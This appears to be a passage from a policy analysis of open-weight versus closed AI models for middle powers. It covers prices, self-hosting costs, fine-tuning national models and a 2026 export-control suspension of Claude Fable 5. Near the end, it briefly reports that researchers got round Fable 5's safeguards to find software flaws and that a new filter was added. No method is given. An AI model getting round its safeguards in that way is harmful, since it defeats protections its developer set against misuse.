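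The closed developers' own product lines are further evidence. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which scored 156 on Epoch's index, and twelve days later the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 149 and 146. Customers who choose the smaller models accept a score 7 to 10 points lower, about the average gap between open and closed models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released the following month, scored 152, more than either of the smaller models. OpenAI probably wouldn't sell them if few customers wanted them, though the scores don't measure demand.

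Spending gives a different impression. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, costs $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Many customers are paying more than twenty times as much per token as they have to. Some may do so out of habit or distrust of Chinese suppliers, but it is implausible that none needs the better model. Both impressions can be correct, because cheap models may handle most of the volume while expensive ones handle the work people will pay most for.

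### The claim that models are becoming a commodity

Grogan argued in March 2026 that AI models had already become a commodity, meaning that many suppliers sell much the same product and so compete on price. If he is right, a country loses little by using open weights and should put public money into data and applications instead.

He starts from the premise that returns to training are flattening, which the evidence from 2026 supports poorly. He adds that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 (the first stage, in which a model learns from text) than GPT-4.5 and got a better model, which he takes as proof that top capability no longer requires enormous spending on pretraining. The example does show that size alone doesn't determine capability. But OpenAI shifted its effort to later training and longer reasoning, which also need chips, so a developer with more chips may keep its advantage.

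Grogan's next premise is that open models have caught up for most tasks, and at low cost. DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million for R1, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected $5 billion to $10 billion for frontier models by 2025 or 2026. Grogan calls this a thousandfold difference, but Amodei was talking about future models, and R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which already existed. Epoch's estimates suggest an eightfold saving in compute for the updated R1, which is large but far less than a thousandfold. The premise also covers only most tasks, and the remaining ones may be those that matter for competition.

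Grogan then argues that customers can easily leave a model supplier because anyone can replace an API "in an afternoon", whereas cloud companies hold their customers' data and have spent years building their services into customers' systems. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns however that dependence on a supplier can build up unnoticed through proprietary interfaces, data formats and staff who know only one system. Grogan is probably right about chatbots, but replacing the model behind an agent that a company has tuned to it over a year would probably take longer than an afternoon.

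Grogan concludes that profits will go to whoever has private data, working deployments and customers' trust, while model developers have to sell near cost. Silicon Continent agrees in part, saying that open weights limit what closed developers can charge, so users keep most of the value. But the developers' revenue is hard to reconcile with Grogan's conclusion. By his own figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $3 billion in May 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of that year, and Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion by August 2026. Grogan could answer that revenue isn't profit, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money when he wrote. Still, customers don't usually increase their spending on a product sevenfold in eight months when they regard free alternatives as equivalent.

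Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who now works for OpenAI, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that developers earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. On this account, each level of capability becomes a commodity once competitors catch up, but the newest level is never a commodity. The commodity claim then holds for threshold uses on any trajectory, but for competitive uses only in a slowdown, when there is no new level to pay for.

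Francis points out that successful open models could help cause the slowdown in which they look best. Research and training can take up more than half of a leading developer's compute costs, and a firm that hosts someone else's open weights avoids that expense. If such firms take enough customers, closed developers will have less money to improve their models.

### The claim that middle powers must import the best models

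Leicht assumes the opposite about quality. He argues that middle powers should secure access to the best closed models through long-term agreements with the mostly American companies that build them, and treat weaker domestic models as a backup. He thinks the odds of needing the best model are high enough that a responsible government shouldn't go without it, though he doesn't say every use needs it.

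Leicht's reason is that countries will compete on thin margins in business and security, and that governments will have to cope with whatever other people's AI produces. His business examples are high-frequency trading and AI development itself, where tiny advantages decide who wins. He expects the same pressure to spread to whole national industries. It may, but those two markets are extreme cases, and a hospital or a regional bus company doesn't compete with foreign rivals on the quality of its language model. The Tony Blair Institute puts more emphasis on how well a country builds applications and gets people to use them. Leicht accepts much of this. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, though the model being adapted is still the best one. Leicht's case is stronger on security, because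 an opponent sets the standard a country has to meet.

Leicht then argues that middle powers can't build such models themselves. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity that America had a year earlier. He doesn't expect a new method to remove the need for scale. He also argues that following close behind is a poor business, because the follower's costs rise with the leader's while most of the revenue goes to the leader. Governments may then protect their national champions by making officials use inferior products. This is convincing for a single country, but Leicht himself thinks Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could together afford an attempt, which he estimates would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He also thinks no treasury would currently agree to pay its share. Reed, who interviewed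 him, presents him as a supporter of the project, but in the interview Leicht recommends it mainly to countries that are convinced that having the very best model is decisive.

He considers open weights too unreliable to fill the gap. They are usually a generation behind, American companies find it hard to make money from giving away strong models, and Chinese companies might stop releasing theirs once other countries depend on them. Stopping would affect only future models, not weights that users already have. Chatham House thinks open models make hedging practical, because a country can adapt several of them and also buy closed services without depending on any one provider. Hedging requires skilled staff and careful procurement, and it can make Washington, Beijing and European suppliers suspicious at the same time. Chatham House thinks it suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which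 can afford the extra cost.

Finally, Leicht argues that governments can make imports dependable through a method he calls compute for access. A country helps to build data centres, which American developers need because demand for answers exceeds their capacity. In return, the developers promise its market the same models on the same terms as the American market. He thinks a gigawatt of capacity, ready within one to two years, would be a good offer. The developers would then have their own reasons to lobby Washington against restrictions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) supports the premise about capacity, estimating that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Leicht acknowledges that the same shortage could also tempt a supplier to serve its home market first.

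Events in June 2026 tested this idea. Brookings recounts that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Leicht replies that this did not break the equal access he proposes, since Americans lost the models too. They did, but the directive targeted foreigners, and a company that can check nationality could comply with the next one and keep its American customers. Earlier agreements are not encouraging either. Leicht reports that the United States brought food standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain, and that OpenAI backed away from its part of the plan.

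Ball offers some reassurance from the American side, arguing that companies are building data centres worth $100 billion on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that cutting off allies would undermine this. Leicht still wants protection against a cut-off. He recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and, as a fallback, a slightly weaker model from an allied country's developer, such as Mistral. An open-weight model on a country's own machines would serve much the same purpose, so he is recommending something like the open models that he warns against relying on.

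Leicht said that if a group of countries built an open model that stayed four months behind the leader, it would not help if those four months compound, meaning that the leader uses its better model to pull further ahead in research and software. In that case, he thinks only having one's own frontier model gives certainty, and every other strategy, including imports, is a hedge. A lead compounds this way only if better models make the next ones come sooner, as the acceleration trajectory assumes. Otherwise, a country four months behind this year will still be roughly four months behind next year.

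## Efficiency and the cost of running open models

For threshold uses, where an open model is good enough, the main reason to choose one is usually its price. In 2025 open models cost more than 80 per cent less per token than closed ones, yet customers spent almost all their money on closed models. This is partly because the price per token is a poor guide to the final bill. Models need different numbers of tokens for the same task, and a buyer who runs a model on its own machines pays for the machines even when they are idle.

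### Why open weights are cheaper

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so companies that host the same model have to compete on price and speed. Only the owner of a closed model and its licensed partners can sell access to it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to model hosts. They counted 16 companies selling DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

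*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open models had ten or more hosts, but 137 had only one, so a buyer who picks an obscure model gains little from the competition. Licences can also limit competition. Moonshot AI requires large hosting companies to negotiate before they sell Kimi K3, and it charged $15 per million output tokens for the model at launch. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), that was half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times the price of GLM-5.2, another open model.

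Users can also save by picking a smaller model. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. Demirer and colleagues found that people who used models for translation chose much weaker ones than programmers did and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. Closed developers also sell small models, but customers can't run them on their own laptops.

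Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, makes it cheaper to run by rounding each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding can make the answers worse, so users have to test the compressed model. Some compressed models are good enough for serious work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed its break-in with a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. But Moonshot AI already publishes Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format (hfviewer, *Kimi K3, previewed*, 2026), so its users can't make the same saving again.

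The cost of running a model also depends on the serving software. A good server processes many requests together, so the chips read the weights from memory once for the whole batch. Much of this software is free, but hosts differ widely in how well they tune it. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open model, 14 per cent ran more than five times as fast as the slowest. Prices for identical weights also varied greatly. A low price can be a sign that the host has compressed the model further or reduced the maximum length of text it accepts.

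### Nagle and Yue's estimate of the unused savings

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. OpenRouter handles a little under 1 per cent of the market for API access to models. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models cost $0.23, or 87 per cent less. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones. Yet closed models accounted for 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than comparable closed ones.

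They then estimated what customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, and if they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's usage moved to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75 per cent on GPQA at $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent at $2.00. In the median case, switching would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 71 per cent. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, that gives a saving of $24.8 billion. Other ways of matching the models and estimating the market give savings of between $20 billion and $48 billion.

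The estimate is probably too high. Nagle and Yue assumed that an open model would use the same number of tokens as the closed model it replaced, but an open model that needs twice as many tokens for a task costs twice as much per task as its price suggests. They also assumed that a market they barely observed behaves like OpenRouter, but they argue that OpenRouter attracts customers who like to experiment, so other buyers may neglect open models even more. They acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by switching to newer closed models instead.

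Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would pay if those models vanished and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase across the whole market was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. Cheap closed models were therefore nearly as good a deal as open ones in 2025, though they might have cost more without open competitors.

Most of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from closed developers to their customers. Most of those developers are based in the United States, so the gain to the US economy would be much smaller than the headline figure. For a country that imports its models, the savings would be a gain to its economy, because the money would otherwise go abroad.

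Use of open models has risen sharply since the study. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. The number of tokens these companies processed still nearly tripled, because total use grew almost eightfold. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* includes a mid-2026 snapshot in which open-weight models had 69 per cent of the tokens.

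Closed models could still be getting most of the money. At 2025's average prices, their 31 per cent of tokens would bring in nearly four fifths of the spending. The price gap seems to have lasted. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still put open models at about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of equal measured capability.

### Price per token and cost per task

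Buyers pay for tokens, but what they want is finished work. Artificial Analysis records what it costs to run its whole set of tests on each model, which takes into account how many tokens the model uses. Taboga reports these costs alongside the list prices:

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
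| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the test suite on it cost only 29 per cent less. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest of the six. GLM-5.2 kept almost all of its price advantage and was the fastest. The cheapest model was closed, so a buyer who compares only open models may miss it.

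These figures measure the cost of attempting the tests, whether or not the answers were right. A buyer also has to count the failures:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a closed model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while an open one costs $0.13 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The cost ratio is about that of Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, but the success rates are invented. If software can check the answers for free, a completed task costs $1.11 with the closed model and $0.22 with the open one. If an employee has to spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, it costs $12.22 with the closed model and $16.88 with the open one. In this example, the closed model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $1.60. These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, so they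 understate the cost of using a model that can't do the task.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models by their error rate on the hardest GPQA questions and the cost of running the test. Open models had the lowest error rates at low and medium cost, but closed models had the lowest overall. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) ran 26 models on a security benchmark and found that their costs differed far more than their results. Among the leading models, spending more brought no measurable improvement. When each model had a budget of 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, at a cost of $2. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages, Kimi K3 scored highest, at a cost of $27, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the margin of error.

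A company can settle the matter by testing models on its own work. Frank reports in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, did this and moved from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Taboga puts the reported savings at several million dollars. Lindy runs one product at high volume, so it could spread the cost of testing over many requests. A firm with a hundred small uses would have to repeat the testing for each one.

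### Why closed models keep most of the spending

One reason to pay for a better model is that its answers need less checking, and tokens are often cheap compared with the time of the employee who does the checking. Nagle and Yue list several other reasons. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as reliability. Large suppliers accept legal responsibility that a small host may not. Some buyers don't know that better and cheaper models exist, and others wrongly believe that a Chinese model sends their data to China even when it runs on their own servers. Nagle and Yue could not measure how much each reason contributes. Their relative importance matters to a government because information can correct a mistaken belief but can't make a model more reliable.

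Taboga thinks customers mostly buy a finished service, and the weights are only one part of it. A coding assistant also needs search, fast servers, a contract, connections to other programs and software that manages the model's work. Companies that need all of this may still find a cheap model expensive to use.

Customers respond to price mainly when they choose between hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent raises its sales by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, compared different models and found that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. People seem to choose a model for what it can do and then look for the cheapest host. The OpenRouter figure understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more. Even so, competition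 between hosts does much more to lower the price of open models than to draw customers away from closed ones.

Lower prices don't necessarily reduce total spending. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, and Taboga argues that cheaper tokens encouraged companies to use far more of them. Demirer and colleagues doubt that this effect is strong enough to raise total spending in the short run. Over several years, it could raise spending as companies build new products around cheap models. A ministry that moves to open models should therefore expect to get more work done for its money, but it may not spend less.

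### The memory a large model needs

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, which is half a byte, the weights take up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3's published files total 1.56 terabytes, probably because the format adds scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, must hold all of this in their fast memory, along with the text they are working on. For Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, the cloud company ThakiCloud, in *Kimi K2.6*, recommends about eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together hold 640 gigabytes. That is 28 per cent more than the weights need at 4 bits. Adding the same margin to K3's files gives about 2 terabytes.

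| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 1.4 TB of weights | Chips for about 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 25 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 15 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 5 | 7 |

Moonshot AI tested K3 on the H200, among other chips, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so in practice a buyer needs two H200 servers to run the model.

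A host with thousands of customers needs the same minimum hardware but can spread the cost across them. Because K3 uses only a small share of its weights for each token, the same chips can serve many people at once. A very large mixture-of-experts model is therefore cheaper per user for a busy host than for a small office. Even Moonshot AI, K3's developer, had to pause new subscriptions soon after launching the model because demand exceeded its capacity.

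### When self-hosting pays

Brookings says that open models can be much more cost-effective over the longer term than continual payments to closed providers. Whether they are depends on how busy the buyer's machines are:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

Suppose a set of machines costs $60 an hour and can produce 4 million output tokens an hour when fully used. Each million tokens then costs $15. The hourly bill stays the same when the machines are less busy, so each million tokens costs $30 at half use and $150 at 10 per cent.

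The $60 and the 4 million are illustrative, but $15 is also Moonshot AI's list price for K3. Nagle and Yue treat the prices of competing hosts as a guide to the cost of serving a model. On that reasoning, the table takes the list prices of K3 and GLM-5.2 as the cost of running them on fully used machines:

| Utilisation | Kimi K3, per million output tokens | GLM-5.2, per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
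| 100 per cent | $15.00 | $4.40 |
| 50 per cent | $30.00 | $8.80 |
| 10 per cent | $150.00 | $44.00 |

Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so running K3 in-house is cheaper only if the machines are busy more than 30 per cent of the time. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, at $30, the threshold is 50 per cent. K3 also uses more tokens per task, so when the comparison is based on the cost of running the full test suite, the thresholds rise to 43 per cent against Fable 5 and 71 per cent against Sol. GLM-5.2 is much easier to justify because it becomes cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8 at about 19 per cent utilisation, provided it can do the work.

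An office that keeps its machines fully busy for 40 hours a week uses 24 per cent of their capacity. At that level, GLM-5.2 is cheaper than Opus 4.8, but K3 is not cheaper than Fable 5. Running long jobs overnight or sharing the machines among several ministries, hospitals or universities would use more of the capacity.

These break-even points are rough. Moonshot AI's price may include a profit, in which case an efficient buyer could do better than the table suggests. But a small team will probably tune its servers less well than a specialist host, and the calculation leaves out engineers' salaries.

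Customers who rent an open model from a host pay the same rate, $15 or $4.40, however little they use it, because the host bears the cost of idle machines. For most organisations this is the cheapest way to use a large open model. Running their own copy makes sense if they need to keep data on site or have a heavy, steady workload.

### The savings on each trajectory

In a **slowdown**, open models would nearly match the best closed ones, so the savings would extend to almost every use. Hosts would have years to tune their software for the same few models, and buyers could keep their machines for longer without falling behind. But closed developers would have little advantage in quality and would have to compete on price. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, finds in its model that a closed developer's best response to a cheap open rival is to cut prices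 for mid-range users. Many buyers would then get much of the saving without switching to open models.

With a **steady lag**, buyers get the savings on each new threshold use a few months after closed models first make it possible. After that, prices fall fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, and that none of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed that February. When models change this quickly, a buyer that sizes its data centre for one model takes a risk that it could avoid by renting from a host.

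With a **widening lag**, open models would stay cheap for the uses they already handle, but on harder work they would fail more often relative to closed models. At the same price per attempt, an open model that succeeds on 30 per cent of a firm's tasks costs twice as much per completed task as a model closer to the frontier that succeeds on 60 per cent. Closed developers would also face less competition for their best models and could charge more for them.

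In an **acceleration**, the cost of chips could matter more than the cost of models. If demand for AI grows faster than the supply of chips, the hourly cost in the formula rises for hosts and anyone renting machines, even though the weights are free. Closed developers would pay more for chips too, so open models might remain relatively cheap. But if the best models could do much more valuable work, saving a few dollars per million tokens would be a weak reason to use anything else. Buyers would still save by using open models for routine work, as long as they could find the chips to run them.

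## Adaptability, interoperability and the freedom to change supplier

Some buyers would choose open weights even if they cost as much as a closed service, because they want to change the model or be sure of keeping it. Adaptability is the ability to change a model for one's own purpose. Interoperability is the ability to replace one component of a system without rebuilding the rest. Open weights make a model much more adaptable but do less for interoperability, which comes mainly from shared interfaces that closed models also use.

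### What a user can change

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task. A hospital that wants discharge letters in its own style, for instance, can collect a few thousand pairs of clinical notes and finished letters and train the model on them. A common shortcut is to keep the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, often about 1 per cent of the size of the original set, which the server loads alongside the model.

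Adapting a model to a new language takes more work. The team usually trains the model on a large quantity of ordinary text in that language before training it on examples of questions and answers. It may also replace part of the model's token vocabulary, because a vocabulary drawn mostly from English splits Ukrainian words into many pieces, and each piece costs money to process. Only someone with the weights can change the vocabulary.

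Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and charges for its use. This is enough for many companies. But the examples leave the customer's control, the copy runs only on servers that the developer chooses, and it stops working when the developer retires the base model. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company can't use the service to train on them.

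Holders of weights can also keep using the same version for as long as they like. A tax office that has tested a model on ten thousand old cases would have to repeat the tests if the model changed. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also announced a price cut, from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, so customers who accept the changes benefit. Customers of a closed service can usually keep calling an older version for a while, but the owner decides for how long and can alter the safety filters around it at any time. Holders of weights who stay on an old version have to find and repair its faults themselves.

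Finally, open-weight models can run without any outside connection. An opinion article in Daily Sabah (2026) on Türkiye's AI policy says the necessary hardware is within reach of a medium-sized public institution. It adds that staff without a good internal tool paste contracts and customer records into foreign chatbots from their personal accounts. An internal model prevents this only if it is about as useful as the chatbots, and running one well takes expertise that many institutions lack.

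### National models built on open weights

Governments have used this freedom mostly to make models for their own languages. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, summarises 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, as of January 2026. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers built them. Seventeen teams trained from scratch, 19 started from open weights, and four did both. The 23 projects that used open weights named 36 base models, since some used several, and 35 of the 36 came from five families:

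| Model family | Developer | Times used as a base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper, which turns speech into text | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT build on Llama, and Poland's PLLuM builds on Mistral's models. The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, in September 2025, a few months after announcing a huge data centre with American partners. Most of the 50 projects also let others build on their models. Thirty-seven have published weights, 26 of them under permissive licences, and six more have promised to publish theirs.

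In Ukraine, for example, the digital ministry and Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, chose Google's Gemma as the base for a national model. Kyivstar is funding and leading the work and will hand the finished model to the state, which planned a first test version for spring 2026, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. The public chose the name Siaivo, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Siaivo*. The developers want the model to handle Ukrainian, Russian, Crimean Tatar and minority dialects, for both military and civilian use. Total Telecom reports that they are selecting the training data carefully, partly to keep out Russian influence, and intend to store and process sensitive data in Ukraine.

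Ukraine is less independent of Google than this suggests. The project uses Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building models, and StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google’s Gemma Framework* reports that the initial training takes place on Google's computers. But once the ministry has the finished weights, it can move them to Ukrainian machines, and Google can't take them back.

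### How long an adapted model stays ahead

An adapted model is worth its cost only if it beats the available general models, including those released during its development. The best evidence for Ukrainian comes from INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, which built a separate model called MamayLM. Version 1.0 builds on Gemma 3 and comes in versions with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, both small enough to run on a single chip. INSAIT says MamayLM beats open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in conversations about Ukrainian subjects.

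Google released Gemma 3, the base for MamayLM, in March 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 mini that August. If INSAIT is right, an older model with local training beat a general one released five months after its base. But INSAIT is reporting on its own product, and GPT-5 mini is the cheaper version of GPT-5. The result doesn't show that MamayLM beats GPT-5 itself, or that it would beat the newer Gemma 4 as released, with no added Ukrainian training. The comparison with Gemma 4 matters more to a ministry, because Gemma 4 is free and the ministry could use it without a training project.

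A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose adaptation adds a certain number of points on a local task, while general models gain points on the same task every year as they improve. The adapted model starts one lag behind the best closed models, and the team needs some months to do the work. Its lead over the best closed model on the day it is finished, in months, is then:

lead = 12 × (gain from adaptation ÷ yearly gain of general models) − lag − months of work

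The table assumes a gain of 10 points and three months of work, with the speeds and lags used earlier for the four scaling trajectories.

| Trajectory | Yearly gain of general models (points) | Lag (months) | Lead of the adapted model (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 3 | 4 | 33 |
| Steady lag | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Widening lag | 15 | 9 | None |
| Acceleration | 30 | 4 | None |

The 10 points and the three months are invented, and a different gain would change every row. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers: the benefit of adaptation lasts for years when general models stand still, but hardly any time when they improve quickly.

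However, general models improve faster at some things than others. They have become good at Ukrainian, which has plenty of text online. Crimean Tatar has far less, and the big developers have little commercial reason to look for more, so a local team could stay ahead for much longer. Knowledge that exists only in a ministry's files never reaches general models through training, but a user can often add the relevant documents to each request, which can also work with closed models.

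The teams behave as if an adapted model soon goes out of date. INSAIT built its first MamayLM on Gemma 2 and the next on Gemma 3. It also changed the base of its Bulgarian model, BgGPT, between versions, which is why Consensus Drift lists the base as Mistral and Odessa Journal lists it as Gemma. AI Singapore has likewise changed the base of its SEA-LION models.

The collected text, the corrected examples, the tests and the people who know how to use them carry over from one model version to the next. Daily Sabah similarly argues that institutions should care less about owning a model than about owning the process that improves it with their own data. A government should therefore budget for adaptation as a recurring expense, which is worthwhile only while somebody keeps publishing better base models.

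### Where interoperability comes from

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) claims that open weights turn AI into shared infrastructure that anyone can build on "without supplier lock-in". It compares open weights to the internet's protocols, which let competing networks and services work together. Its author works for Reflection AI, which has a commercial interest in open models.

Protocols and weights serve different purposes. Internet equipment from rival manufacturers works together because it follows the same published rules, even if the manufacturers keep their designs secret. The closest equivalent to these protocols in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

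The owner of a tool, such as a clinic's appointment database, writes a small program called a server. The server lists in a standard format what the tool can do and what information it needs, for example "book an appointment: patient, doctor, date". An AI application connects to the server, fetches the list and gives it to the model along with the user's request. When the model replies with a booking request, the application passes it to the server and adds the result to the model's input.

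Without a standard, every application needs its own connector for every tool. Five applications and 40 tools would need 5 × 40 = 200 connectors. If all of them follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers write 5 + 40 = 45 pieces of software, and a clinic can replace its model without changing its database.

Anthropic, a closed developer, published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A clinic can therefore replace one closed model with another and keep its tools, so interoperability doesn't require open weights. Many hosts and most free serving programs also accept requests in OpenAI's API format, so a customer can often redirect an application by changing an address and a model name. This may well take only an afternoon, as Grogan claims, but finding and rewriting the old instructions that the new model misunderstands takes longer.

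Open weights alone are also not enough to make changing supplier easy. If a hospital has trained a small set of extra weights for Llama, those weights won't work with Qwen, even though anyone can download both models. A model with a new internal design can't run until somebody has written software that supports it.

Türkiye's Evren platform opened for general access in September 2026. According to Daily Sabah, it offers 11 open-weight language models through a single interface and processes data on infrastructure in the country. The interface lets users switch between models, and the open weights allow Türkiye to run all 11 itself.

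| What the buyer wants to replace | With a closed model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or data source | Easy if both sides use MCP | Easy if both sides use MCP |
| The model | Change the address, then retest | Change the address, then retest |
| The company that runs the model | Only the owner's partners | Any host the licence allows, or the buyer |
| The chips | The owner or its partners decide | The buyer decides, if the software exists |
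| The supplier, while keeping a fine-tuned version | Impossible | Copy the files, but stay with the same model family |

Open weights therefore add the freedom to keep a model while changing everything it runs on. A buyer that only wants to compare closed suppliers and switch between them gets most of what it needs from shared interfaces.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, customers of a closed model lost access to it overnight for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a US government directive to stop all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government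 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the export restriction the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises companies to search their internal tools and automated workflows for calls to the two models, because software set to use the latest version might have switched to Fable 5 without anyone noticing.

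Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order took away a capability that people abroad could still get from other models. The US government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

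Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. The service sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 on its own code in June could not count on the same results in July.

The practical damage was probably modest. The model was three days old when it disappeared, so few organisations can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Companies that had begun to build it in probably went back to earlier models, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports a British member of parliament's complaint that hospitals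 had suddenly lost access. The complaint is true but gives little indication of how much the hospitals were using the model.

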